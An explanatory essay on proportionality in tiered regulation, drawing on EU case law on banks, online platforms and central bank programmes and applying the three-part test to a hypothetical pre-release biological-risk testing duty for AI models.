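# Proportionality as a design principle for tiered AI oversight

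## What proportionality means and how a tiered rule is built

Proportionality is the principle that the burden of a rule should match its purpose. Judges use it to strike down measures that go further than their purpose requires. Financial regulators use it to justify lighter rules for small banks than for large ones. More recently, lawmakers have applied it to artificial intelligence, usually by sorting AI systems, models or developers into tiers and putting heavier duties on the higher ones. Most of the problems that can arise in drawing lines between tiers have little to do with AI itself.

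### Two meanings of one word

In law, proportionality protects people and firms against the state. Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve the aims of the treaties. Alexander (2021) explains in *Financial Inclusion and Banking Regulation* that a government may restrict property or the freedom to run a business for a valid public purpose, but only in proportion to that purpose. EU courts check this with a three-part test of suitability, necessity and balance. The principle binds the officials who apply a law as well as those who write it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a 2026 article in *Science*, makes this point about the EU's regulator for AI models, whose demands must be proportionate to their objective.

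Bank regulators use "proportionality" in a more specific sense. In *Proportionality in financial regulation*, Fernando Restoy (2019), speaking as chairman of the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, started from the legal idea that rules, sanctions and oversight should go no further than policy requires. He then turned to tailoring, which means fitting requirements to a firm's size, complexity, risk profile and systemic importance (the damage its failure would do to the rest of the financial system).

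A rule can be proportionate in one of these senses but not the other. A single duty for every firm in an industry, large or small, is proportionate in the legal sense if nothing lighter would do the job, while a carefully graduated scheme is legally disproportionate if its top tier contains a duty that achieves nothing. Article 5(4), as worded, only forbids doing too much, whereas a regulator who tailors rules also has to worry about asking too little of a dangerous firm.

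Confusing the two meanings can make an exemption for small firms seem to follow from a legal principle that doesn't require it. Restoy warns that such exemptions can become a hidden subsidy, and that simpler rules, being less sensitive to risk, can encourage the firms under them to take more of it. He would therefore keep the basic capital and liquidity safeguards for every bank, make sure supervisors still see the overall risk of banks under simplified rules, and not protect small banks from competition. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international bank standards, adds in its guidance *Application of proportionality* (2026) that simpler rules should also be more conservative, to make up for being less sensitive to differences in risk.

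### The parts of a tiered rule

Every tiered rule has an indicator, the measured feature that decides the tier, and at least one threshold, the value of the indicator at which a firm moves into another tier. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a legislator who uses training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) as the indicator and applies more scrutiny above a threshold such as 10^26 FLOP than below it. The rule also needs duties attached to each threshold and a procedure for entering and leaving a tier.

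An indicator has to be practical as well as relevant. The California report recommends considering when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, a developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can count users only after release, so a threshold based on user numbers comes too late to trigger duties about how the model is trained.

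The procedural details of a tiered rule matter a good deal. The rule has to set the date or period of measurement, how long a firm has to comply after crossing a threshold, what happens if it shrinks again, and whether an official may override the threshold. According to *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a study for the US Congress, US bank rules typically take total assets from the reports that banks file and measure them over a period, for example by averaging the last four quarters. Regulators can also exclude a bank from some simplified rules if it is small enough to qualify but looks too risky.

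A little notation helps from here on. Write x for the indicator and R for the risk that the regulator actually cares about. Each duty i costs the firm cᵢ a year and applies from a threshold tᵢ. The total burden is then

B(x) = Σ cᵢ, summed over every duty i with tᵢ ≤ x.

The graph of B(x) is a staircase, flat between thresholds and vertical at each one. R usually has no such steps. The California report observes that most risks vary continuously, and that a threshold can only use what someone can measure. So a tiered rule has two separate defects, and fixing one does not fix the other. The indicator x only approximates R, and B(x) jumps where R climbs gradually.

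### A worked example

Suppose a legislature wants to prevent accidents at chemical warehouses and chooses tonnes in storage as its indicator. Every warehouse must register, which costs €5,000 a year. Those with 50 tonnes or more must also pay €45,000 a year for inspections, and those with 100 tonnes or more must also employ a safety team for €250,000 a year. B(x) is therefore €5,000 below 50 tonnes, €50,000 from 50 tonnes and €300,000 from 100 tonnes. Let R be the damage to neighbours that an engineer would expect in an average year if the warehouse took none of these precautions.

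| Warehouse | Contents | x (tonnes) | R (€ a year) | B(x) (€ a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Solvent | 99 | 396,000 | 50,000 |
| South | Solvent | 101 | 404,000 | 300,000 |
| School Lane | Ammonium nitrate, beside a school | 20 | 2,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Saltworks | Table salt | 500 | 1,000 | 300,000 |

School Lane shows under-inclusion, because the most dangerous site on the list only has to register. Saltworks shows over-inclusion, because it has to pay for a safety team when what it holds is table salt. Both terms only make sense relative to a purpose. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) describes a definition as over-inclusive when it covers cases that don't need regulating according to the regulation's own objective, so if this law were about lorry traffic, Saltworks would belong in the top tier.

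South holds 2% more solvent than North and poses 2% more risk, but bears six times the burden. This is a cliff, a jump in total burden caused by a very small change in the indicator. Viswanathan, in *The Hidden Costs of Cliff Effects in Regulatory Regimes*, describes a cliff as a case where two entities in nearly identical situations face very different financial consequences.

The legislature may have put the line in the right place despite the cliff. Suppose the safety team prevents €2,500 of damage for each tonne of solvent. At 100 tonnes it prevents €250,000, exactly what it costs, so 100 tonnes is the right place to start requiring one. The cliff exists because South pays for the team and the neighbours get the benefit. If South ships two tonnes elsewhere, it saves €250,000 a year, while the expected damage next door rises from €151,500 (with the team) to €396,000 (without it), leaving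 the inspections aside.

Surprisingly, that response is hardly bad for society overall in this case. Safety spending and damage together come to €401,500 if South stays the same size and €396,000 if it shrinks, before counting what the two tonnes were worth to South and any harm they do in their new location. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, uses a formal model of the general problem and finds that the incentive to shrink below an exemption line can be too weak as well as too strong. Regulated output still does some harm, so a firm that produces less to escape a duty doesn't always leave the public worse off.

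South's owner has a cheaper option, though. He can build a wall down the middle and put each half, with 50.5 tonnes of solvent, in its own company. Each company pays €50,000, so the total falls from €300,000 to €100,000, but the same solvent is still under the same roof and R is still €404,000. This is arbitrage, which means lowering the burden by changing what is measured or where the activity is located, without lowering the risk. Labonte and Perkins describe the banking version as banks structuring themselves to avoid regulation rather than for business reasons.

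Charging every warehouse €2,500 per tonne from the first tonne would avoid the cliff. North would then pay €247,500 and South €252,500. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (2021) calls law "smooth" when a gradual change in the input produces a gradual change in the output, and "bumpy" when a gradual change sometimes changes everything and sometimes nothing. The advantage of smooth law is that if the legislator misplaces a line slightly, the result is only slightly wrong. But many duties, such as employing a safety team, can't be divided as easily as a charge.

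### Why regulators draw lines anyway

That indivisibility is the main economic argument for tiers. Bradford, in *Does Size Matter* (2004), splits the cost of complying with a regulation into a fixed part, FC, and a part that grows with the size of the firm or transaction. In the simplest version the variable cost is α per unit of size and the benefit to society is β per unit. The regulation then costs more than it achieves wherever

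FC + α × size > β × size, which is the same as size < FC / (β − α).

For the safety team, FC is €250,000, α is zero and β is €2,500, which gives the 100-tonne threshold. Labonte and Perkins illustrate the effect of fixed costs with a bank that has a staff of 20 and must hire one more accountant to comply with a new rule, while a large bank already has whole departments of accountants.

Richard Pierce, a law professor, objected that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the harms that regulation tries to prevent. Bradford answers that this moves the break-even point but doesn't eliminate it. As size approaches zero, the benefit of regulating approaches zero while the cost approaches FC, so there is always some size below which regulating costs more than it gains. The argument is sound only if harm shrinks along with the measured size, and School Lane, with its 20 tonnes of ammonium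 nitrate, is a case where it doesn't. Bradford also concedes that the case for exemptions becomes more ambiguous once one counts the cost of running them.

Supervisors' time is also limited, and Restoy treats allocating it as a distinct purpose of proportionality. Proportionality directs supervisors toward firms that are systemically important or high-risk, and lighter supervision of small, healthy banks follows as a by-product. Firms also want to know their status, and a single published number lets a bank and its competitors work out which tier the bank is in without a lawyer.

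### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgment

The alternative is to drop the thresholds, tell every warehouse to take "reasonable precautions", and let an official or a judge decide each case. Lawyers call this a standard, as opposed to a rule. Louis Kaplow, whose work shaped the economic analysis of this choice, argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. The difference is whether the law gets its content before or after people act.

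So the answer depends heavily on how often the situation comes up. A legislature pays for the studies behind a rule once, and the people the rule covers don't have to repeat them. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, therefore favours rules for frequent activities and standards for situations so varied that any particular one is rare. In the warehouse example, suppose an engineer can estimate R properly for €20,000 per site. The estimate is worth the money at School Lane and Saltworks. Across thousands of small solvent stores, it would cost four times as much as registration and mostly confirm what could already be inferred from the tonnage.

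Kaplow doubts the common assumption that judging cases individually is more accurate than applying a rule. An official with limited time won't consider everything relevant, and a detailed rule can easily make finer distinctions than a hurried judgment does. Even a very refined judgment improves behaviour only if firms can predict it when they act.

It is harder to judge which design better prevents evasion. Labonte and Perkins treat a single bright line as protection against arbitrage, since several complicated criteria give a bank several ways to restructure itself. Kaplow notes that in fields such as tax, spelling everything out in advance can make the law easier to evade. Both can be right, because evasion seems to depend on how easily a firm can change the indicator without changing its activity, which for South took one wall.

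In practice regulators combine the two. The Basel Committee says that simple rules for sorting banks work for most but not necessarily all, and that supervisors can deal with the rest if they keep some discretion. That discretion would let an inspector move School Lane up a tier, but it would also remove some of the predictability that justified the line.

The duties themselves can also be written as specific rules or broad principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they date quickly and invite box-ticking. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends starting mostly with broad principles under close oversight and making them more specific over time. This recommendation depends on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that developers can cope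 with regulatory uncertainty. Someone who rejects those assumptions has reason to want more rules from the start.

Legislators adopted tiered rules for AI largely because they had defined AI so broadly. The European Commission presented its proposal for the EU AI Act as risk-based and proportionate, but Mahler (2022) argues in *Between risk management and proportionality* that its risk levels served mainly to avoid blanket duties on AI, rather than to manage risk. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major AI framework has yet defined an acceptable level of risk in measurable terms.

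## How EU courts test whether a measure is proportionate

A firm that finds its tier's duties too heavy can ask a court to strike them down. EU judges check that the measure has a legitimate aim and apply the three-part test. The wording of the test has barely changed since 1990, but how strictly judges review measures varies greatly, and in many cases this decides the outcome.

### The steps of the test

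Proportionality came into EU law from national law, mainly German law, where it began as a limit on police powers. The jurist Fritz Fleiner described it as a rule against shooting sparrows with cannons. EU judges applied it as an unwritten principle as early as 1956, decades before governments wrote it into the treaties. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union now applies it to both the content and the form of EU action. A protocol to the treaties also requires burdens on firms and citizens to be "commensurate with the objective to be achieved" (Ebers, 2024, *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*).

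The standard formula comes from *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), in which Fedesa, a federation of animal-medicine makers, challenged an EU ban on certain hormones in livestock farming. The European Court of Justice held that a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate objective. If several appropriate measures are available, the legislature must choose the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aims.

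The judges first ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim. This step rarely decides a case, since public health, safety and financial stability are all clearly legitimate aims. But every later step tests the measure against the aim as the legislature worded it, so careful drafters spend time on the wording.

The next test is suitability, which requires the measure to contribute to its aim, though it needn't achieve it alone. The measure must also pursue the aim "in a consistent and systematic manner". For example, a state may restrict betting to protect people from addiction, but in *Gambelli* (2003) EU judges refused to let a state rely on that reason while it encouraged its citizens to play lotteries for the benefit of the treasury. Any tiered rule is open to the same challenge, because each exemption is an inconsistency that needs a justification, and judges have repeatedly had to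 decide when a size threshold provides one.

To show that a measure fails the necessity test, the challenger has to point to another measure that burdens firms less and works equally well. The second condition matters more. In the warehouse example, a signed safety declaration would cost South far less than a safety team, but it counts as an alternative only if it would prevent as much damage.

A measure can be suitable and necessary and still fail on balance. Suppose a safety team at a warehouse with 10 tonnes of solvent would cost €250,000 a year and prevent €25,000 of damage. The team is suitable, and it is necessary if nothing cheaper would prevent the same damage, but it isn't worth the cost.

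The word "appropriate" can be confusing because EU judgments often use it to mean suitable, while German lawyers use "appropriateness" (*Angemessenheit*) for the balancing step. EU judges often skip that step or fold it into necessity. Critics have complained of this practice since the 1990s, according to the entry on the *Principle of Proportionality* in Max-EuP 2012, an online encyclopedia of European private law.

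### How hard the judges look

Fedesa lost its challenge to the hormone ban in *Regina v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food*. The judges reasoned that the treaties gave the EU legislature political responsibility for farm policy, and therefore discretion over it. A court could set the ban aside only if it was "manifestly inappropriate" to its objective. Under this test, it isn't enough for a claimant to show that a better measure existed. National authorities had reached different views of how dangerous the hormones were, and the judges accepted that the legislature could respond to that disagreement with a ban.

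EU courts review the decisions of expert bodies just as lightly, but they also require those bodies to meet procedural duties. In the leading case, the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope, and customs officers later demanded duty on it. Scientific instruments were exempt only if nobody in the Community made an equivalent, and the European Commission had decided that a Philips model was equivalent.

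In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the European Court of Justice accepted that such technical assessments require discretion. But it held that this discretion makes procedural guarantees more important. The institution must examine all the relevant aspects of the case carefully and impartially, hear the person concerned, and give adequate reasons. The Commission had done none of these. It always followed its expert group because it had no other source of information, yet nothing showed that the experts knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to explain what it needed the microscope for, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court invalidated the Commission's decision without ruling on whether the two microscopes were equivalent.

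This constraint is real, but a competent institution can satisfy it, as *Gauweiler* (2015) shows. In 2012 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it might buy the government bonds of euro countries in financial trouble. German claimants argued that this went beyond monetary policy, the only field in which the ECB may act independently. The European Court of Justice gave the ECB a "broad discretion" and repeated the duties from the microscope case. It found the ECB's reasons adequate, although they came from a press release read together with draft legal acts.

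On suitability, the judges found no manifest error in the ECB's account of why interest rates had diverged. Other economists disputed that account, but the judges observed that monetary policy is usually controversial and said they could require only that the ECB use its expertise with care and accuracy. On necessity, they relied on limits built into the programme, such as its focus on bonds with a maturity of up to three years. They addressed balance in a single sentence, stating that the ECB had weighed the interests in play but not listing those interests.

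EU courts review a measure much more strictly when it seriously interferes with fundamental rights. The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telecoms companies store metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where) and make it available to the authorities. *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (Fabbrini, 2015) describes the directive as covering all metadata from every EU citizen's emails, texts and calls for up to two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Justice called this a "particularly serious" interference with privacy and data protection, partly because people who know companies are storing their data may feel constantly watched. The court therefore allowed the legislature less discretion and reviewed the directive strictly.

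The Data Retention Directive had a legitimate aim, fighting serious crime, and the Court of Justice accepted that stored data could help. But the directive failed the necessity test because it covered practically the whole European population without requiring any link between a person and a crime. It also set no objective limits on who could use the data, required no prior check by a court or independent body, and set retention periods without regard to how useful each kind of data was. The Court declared the whole directive invalid.

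The hormone ban and the data retention rules were both blanket measures adopted by the EU legislature. The court upheld the hormone ban even though it may have covered harmless substances, while over-inclusion was the central objection to data retention. A developer who wants to challenge the breadth of an AI tier would therefore try hard to present the case as one about fundamental rights. Commercial freedom alone probably won't be enough. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, but in *Sky Österreich* (2013) the court held that public authorities may limit it in a broad range of ways.

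### The German challenge to light review

Light-touch review led to open conflict in 2020. In 2015 the ECB had begun the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which euro-area central banks bought government bonds to push inflation back up towards 2%. Purchases had reached €1,534.8 billion by May 2017, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018). German citizens sued, and Germany's constitutional court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The legal text setting up the programme, reproduced in *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018), already described it as "a proportionate measure".

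The EU judges agreed. They found no manifest error in the view that the purchases would raise inflation. They found the programme necessary because interest rates were already at their lower bound, the central banks were already buying private assets on a large scale, and it wasn't apparent that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well or as quickly. They also accepted that the central bankers had weighed the interests involved, noting in particular their attention to the risk of losses.

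When the case returned to Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020*, refused to follow that ruling. It objected mainly to how the EU judges had applied the third step. Large bond purchases affect public debt, savings, pensions and house prices, and they keep unviable companies afloat on cheap credit. The EU judges had considered only losses and had weighed none of these effects against the monetary benefit, so in the German judges' view the key element of the test was missing. The German judges also thought that giving the ECB broad discretion while checking only for "manifest" errors would let it widen its own powers bit by bit. They found this inconsistent with trade cases, where EU judges demand statistics or other objective evidence that a member state's restriction works and that nothing milder would.

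The German court called the ruling "simply not comprehensible" and declared that it had no binding force in Germany. It held that nobody could tell whether the programme was proportionate, because the ECB had never documented the balancing. Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part within three months unless the ECB supplied a reasoned assessment.

That demand was easy to meet. The ECB's governing council discussed the programme's proportionality in June 2020 and let the Bundesbank share confidential documents with the German government and parliament, which declared itself satisfied in July. In 2021 the constitutional court rejected an attempt to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for defying the EU's highest court and closed them later that year, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law.

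Academic replies mostly defended the lighter review. Critics of the German court pointed out that weighing competing public interests is a legislator's job, and that national judges, too, usually step in only when the imbalance is manifest. The German court had shown that many European countries use the same steps, but that doesn't mean EU judges must apply the last one as strictly as German judges would. A reply published by ELIAMEP, a Greek policy institute, adds that the case involved no presumption for or against any particular purpose. The only question was whether the ECB was doing monetary or economic policy, so the EU court's review came close to what English lawyers call rationality review, which leaves wide room for policy choices. In a privacy case, by contrast, judges start from the right to privacy and require the state to justify any interference with it.

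The critics seem right about the strictness of review, and the German judges had a fair point about the reasons. Since the microscope case in 1991, EU law has required institutions to examine all the relevant aspects of a decision. If those include foreseeable side effects outside an institution's mandate, the German court was asking for little more than that.

### A ceiling on burden, and perhaps a floor under protection

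All these claimants complained that a public body had done too much. Suppose instead that the neighbours of School Lane, the ammonium nitrate store in the warehouse example, complain that the law does too little. Article 5(4) does not help them, because it forbids only excess. The consistency requirement is little help either. A law that exempts the most dangerous site is hardly systematic, but the operator of a warehouse the law covers normally makes that argument. If it succeeds, the judges strike down the duty for everyone, which leaves the neighbours with less protection.

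German constitutional law has a counterpart to the rule against excess, the *Untermaßverbot*, or prohibition of too little. The constitutional court held in 1975, in a case on abortion, that the state must protect life as well as refrain from taking it. It adopted the term *Untermaßverbot*, which the jurist Claus-Wilhelm Canaris had helped to establish, in a second abortion judgment in 1993. The legislature must provide adequate and effective protection, based on careful fact-finding and defensible assessments.

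Some German scholars, including Karl-Eberhard Hain, have objected that requiring a minimum level of protection adds nothing to the limit on restrictions. If the state may restrict people only as far as effective protection requires, and must restrict them at least that far, the maximum and minimum are the same and the legislature has no choice left. The usual answer is that the two limits refer to different levels of protection. The necessity test requires the mildest way to achieve the aim the legislature has chosen, and that aim can be more ambitious than the constitutional minimum. Parliament is free to choose between that minimum and the most ambitious aim that would survive balancing.

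Judges are lenient in enforcing the minimum level of protection. In its climate decision of March 2021, the German court said it would find a breach only if the state had taken no protective measures, if its measures were manifestly unsuitable or completely inadequate, or if they fell considerably short of the protective goal. The claimants lost on that point but won on another ground, because the law pushed too much of the burden of cutting emissions into the future. In December 2021, other claimants won on the duty to protect. Parliament had made no rules to prevent doctors from disadvantaging disabled patients if intensive-care beds ran out during the pandemic, and the court ordered it to act.

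Human rights law imposes similar positive duties. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, held in *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998) that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, unless this would place an impossible or disproportionate burden on them. *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) is closer to industrial regulation. It concerned a methane explosion that killed 39 people at a rubbish tip near Istanbul, two years after an expert report had warned of the danger. The court held that the right to life obliges states to regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. In 2024 it found that gaps in Switzerland's climate rules breached the right to private and family life. It gave states little discretion over whether to commit to climate targets but wide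 discretion over how to meet them.

EU law recognises a minimum level of protection in principle, but that level is low and hard to enforce. The treaties require the Commission to base its proposals for the internal market on a high level of protection for health and safety. But in *Safety Hi-Tech* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a parallel requirement in environmental policy did not demand the highest level technically possible. Charter rights that correspond to rights in the European Convention on Human Rights have the same meaning and scope, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the Court accepted that the Charter can oblige authorities to pass laws that protect people from others. Member states have also lost cases for inaction, as France did in 1997 for persistently failing to stop farmers from destroying lorryloads of foreign produce.

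It is much harder to make the EU legislature provide a minimum level of protection. In *Carvalho* (2021), families from Europe, Kenya and Fiji argued that the EU's emissions targets were too weak to protect their rights. The judges did not decide that question because they found that the claimants had no standing to sue. Climate change did not affect them any more individually than it affected everyone else. The same reasoning would prevent most people from suing over a widespread danger.

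EU courts insist more firmly on minimum safeguards when the EU's own measure creates the danger. The Court of Justice struck down the Data Retention Directive, which required companies to store communications data, partly because it contained too few rules to protect that data from abuse.

### Running an AI duty through the test

Suppose an EU regulation barred developers from releasing any general-purpose model above a certain size until an accredited outside laboratory had spent 30 days testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the test cost a developer €5 million, including the cost of the delay.

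Nobody would contest the regulation's aim, but its wording would affect which alternatives the developer could propose. If the aim is to "reduce the risk of biological attacks", the developer can propose many other ways of doing that. If it is to "ensure independent verification of safety claims before release", most of those alternatives fail, because a company can't independently verify its own claims. Judges might reject an aim that merely restates the chosen means, so the parties would dispute the wording too.

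On suitability, the developer would argue that 30 days of testing misses problems that millions of users will discover later. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because a measure only has to contribute to its aim. A stronger argument would be that the regulation is inconsistent. If it lets a company use an untested model internally for months, or release a heavily modified version without a new test, the developer can ask why the danger begins only at the first release. The legislature could answer that release is when strangers get access, but it would need a separate answer for the modified versions.

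The parties would mostly dispute necessity, meaning whether a milder measure would work equally well. The developer would propose tests by its own staff with published results, an outside audit of those tests, or a shorter outside test for models that resemble ones already cleared. The company's engineers know the model best and can test it for longer, but their employer loses money with every day of delay. A court applying the *Fedesa* standard would uphold the duty unless the legislature's judgment on this question was manifestly wrong, so evidence that self-testing has missed dangers would make the regulation very hard to overturn.

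Balance can be put as a small calculation. Let p be the probability that an untested model contributes to an attack, d the chance that the test catches the problem in time, and H the harm. The test is worth its cost C if

p × d × H > C.

With C at €5 million, d at one half and H at €10 billion, p has to exceed one in a thousand. Nobody can measure p that accurately, and how much precaution to take given that uncertainty is a matter of principle as much as evidence. EU judges would check that the legislature had considered the evidence and explained its reasoning, rather than pick a figure themselves. A German judge might also ask whether it had considered side effects, such as small developers leaving the market. Ebers, whose paper had the support of the technology industry association CCIA Europe, already criticises the EU AI Act for lacking a risk-benefit analysis and relying too little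 on empirical evidence. Lawyers for a developer would make the same complaint here.

Two changes to the facts would make the court's review stricter. If the laboratory needed to read users' private conversations with the model, the case would be closer to *Digital Rights Ireland*, and the regulation would need strict limits on which conversations could be read, by whom and for how long. If an official used the test results to block one model, the microscope case would apply directly, so the official would have to hear the developer and give reasons specific to that model, and the laboratory's staff would need some knowledge of biology.

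A citizen who thought 30 days was far too short would have much weaker legal options. Under *Carvalho*, the EU courts probably wouldn't hear the complaint. A claim under the German duty to protect would be judged by the lenient standard of the climate decision. If the regulation fully harmonised the field, Germany couldn't add a longer test of its own.

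## When EU courts accept a fixed threshold as a stand-in for risk

A firm can accept that a duty makes sense in general but argue that the firm doesn't belong in the tier that carries it, because its business is safe even though its size is above the threshold. A German development bank, a fashion retailer, Amazon and the owner of TikTok have all made versions of this argument to EU judges, and so far they have all lost. Such cases start in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

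### L-Bank and the €30 billion line

Since 2014 the ECB has directly supervised the euro area's "significant" banks, while national authorities supervise the rest within a common system. A bank with more than €30 billion in assets counts as significant unless "particular circumstances" justify an exception. L-Bank (Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg – Förderbank), a German state's development bank, exceeded that threshold but argued that German authorities could supervise it adequately.

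The General Court rejected L-Bank's claim in 2017 (T-122/15), and the bank appealed. In *Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg* (2019, C-450/17 P), L-Bank argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it should be able to leave the top tier if national supervision would achieve the aims of the law at least as well as ECB supervision (paragraph 33). The judges allowed an exit only if national supervision would achieve them better (paragraphs 55 and 60).

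The difference decided the case. L-Bank's evidence was meant to show that German supervision was sufficient, not that it was better than the ECB's, so the judges treated it as irrelevant (paragraph 70). Late in the first proceedings, the bank had also asserted that German supervision would be better, but the judges found this mere statement "manifestly insufficient" (paragraph 71).

L-Bank also relied on proportionality. The court replied in paragraph 59 that the legislature had already taken proportionality into account when it wrote the criteria and the exception, so the ECB didn't have to check case by case whether national authorities would be better placed to supervise a bank above the threshold. In effect, a firm can't have the three-part test applied again to its own facts. L-Bank complained that nobody could ever prove "particular circumstances" on this reading. The judges disagreed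 (paragraphs 62 and 63), but gave no example of a bank that would qualify.

Moving a bank into direct ECB supervision is much easier than moving it out. The ECB can take over supervision of a smaller bank at any time if that is necessary to apply high standards consistently (paragraph 56).

Tröger (2017), in *How Not To Do Banking Law in the 21st Century*, criticised the General Court for dismissing L-Bank's arguments merely because they addressed the wrong question. He agreed with the judges "without reservation" that a bank's individual risk profile shouldn't decide its tier. Any such assessment is a snapshot, and a bank can change its risk quickly by moving its money into other assets. But a statute confined L-Bank's business model to certain activities in one region, and a regulator could rely on that restriction because the bank had no power to lift it.

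That distinction seems right to me as a matter of design, and it would have given the exception some content. Tröger also thought the judges could have reached the same result for a better reason: euro countries jointly back the banking system through a common rescue fund, so supervision should happen at the level that would bear the cost of a failure.

The legislature gave L-Bank the result it had sought in court. Twelve days after the bank lost its appeal in May 2019, a directive named it among the German development banks excluded from the scope of EU banking law, and the ECB's direct supervision ended that June. The ECB could not have done this itself, because its rules allow exceptions only for individual banks, not for categories of bank.

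### Whose users count towards 45 million

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines, uses the number of users instead. Its top tier starts at an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Platforms in this tier must assess and reduce "systemic risks", pay for independent audits, offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling, publish a database of their advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay a supervisory fee.

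Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other merchants sell through its site. Only the merchants' part is an "online platform" under the Act, because it is the only part where Zalando publishes information from others. The site had more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando attributed about 30 million of them to the merchants, based on the value of the merchants' sales, and said it was therefore below the threshold.

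In September 2025 the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation (T-348/23). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the count includes everyone exposed to the merchants' information, whether or not they bought anything. When Zalando and a merchant sold the same jacket, customers saw a single product page and learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando could not tell which users had seen merchants' information, so the Commission could count all 83 million. To fall below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of them had never seen that information.

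A fixed threshold puts the risk of uncertainty about the indicator on the firm. Zalando objected that the Digital Services Act contains no method for counting users, and that some platforms reported visitors while others reported logged-in customers. The Act allows the Commission to set a method in a supplementary regulation, but the Commission had never done so. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that the judges nonetheless found the rule certain enough. They held that a platform must choose a reliable method that doesn't underestimate its users, and that if other platforms count badly, the fault is theirs, not the Act's.

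That answer works for a platform far above the threshold, because any sensible method would put it in the top tier. It works less well near 45 million users, where the choice of method decides the tier. It also fails when the user count is used for more than assigning tiers. A week after the Zalando judgment, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for 2023, because the Commission had set its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act. Peers (2025) reports in *The Digital Service's Act Main Character* that the Commission appealed.

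Zalando has appealed too (C-724/25 P). MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) lists six grounds, including that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof.

### Amazon's attack on the line itself

The General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), case T-367/23, is the fullest treatment so far of user numbers as a stand-in for risk. Amazon did not dispute that its store had more than 45 million users. It argued that the threshold was unlawful because big online shops don't cause the risks that the Digital Services Act addresses.

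Amazon first argued that online shops can't create systemic risk because they don't depend on each other, unlike banks, where one failure can spread to others. The judges replied that systemic risks under the Act are risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the platforms are connected (paragraph 70). Palumbo, in *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, reads the judgment as rejecting the analogy with financial regulation. Size is therefore a proxy for a platform's risk because a large platform reaches so many people, whereas a large bank is dangerous partly because others depend on it.

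Amazon then argued that illegal and dangerous goods were more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The judges noted that Amazon accepted that such goods could appear on marketplaces of any size (paragraph 144). They added that effective checks in the past didn't rule out many people being exposed in future (paragraph 145). They found no manifest error in the legislature's view that marketplaces above the threshold "may" give rise to systemic risks (paragraph 77).

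Suppose a large marketplace has 100 million users and a small one has 5 million. If a user of the small one is ten times as likely to come across a dangerous product, the large one still exposes twice as many people. The small one exposes more people only if its users are more than twenty times as likely to come across such a product. The number of users measures reach, not likelihood, so the threshold is a good proxy for risk as long as likelihood varies much less than reach does. Amazon produced no evidence that likelihood varies more, and under the lenient standard of review the legislature didn't have to prove that it varies less.

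Amazon also proposed milder designs, such as assessing the qualities of each platform or treating the number as a presumption that a firm could rebut. As in *Fedesa*, the existence of a milder alternative wasn't enough on its own to defeat the measure (paragraph 79), and the judges thought that these options would in any case work less well. Case-by-case assessment would take longer and cost more, which Amazon didn't dispute. It would also delay the duties and use resources that the Commission needed for supervision (paragraphs 84 and 85). A legislature can therefore defend a fixed threshold partly because it is quicker and cheaper to apply.

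The judges also rejected the complaints about cost. Even if the Commission had underestimated the costs in its impact assessment, that alone would not make the duties manifestly disproportionate (paragraph 93). Amazon gave no estimate of the cost of changing its IT systems, and the judges said that consumer protection can justify significant costs in any case (paragraph 120).

In its equal treatment plea, Amazon pointed out that a platform could reach much of one country's population and stay below the threshold. Even if everyone in Sweden used the same site, it would have fewer than 11 million users. The judges answered that such a platform is less likely to create risks at EU level (paragraph 150). That is true given how the legislature defined the aim, but it doesn't address risks within one country, such as risks to a Swedish election. Amazon also objected that retailers selling only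 their own goods escape the duties. The judges found the difference justified because a marketplace publishes information from millions of outside sellers, may not know what it all says and isn't liable for illegal content that it doesn't know about (paragraphs 153 to 155).

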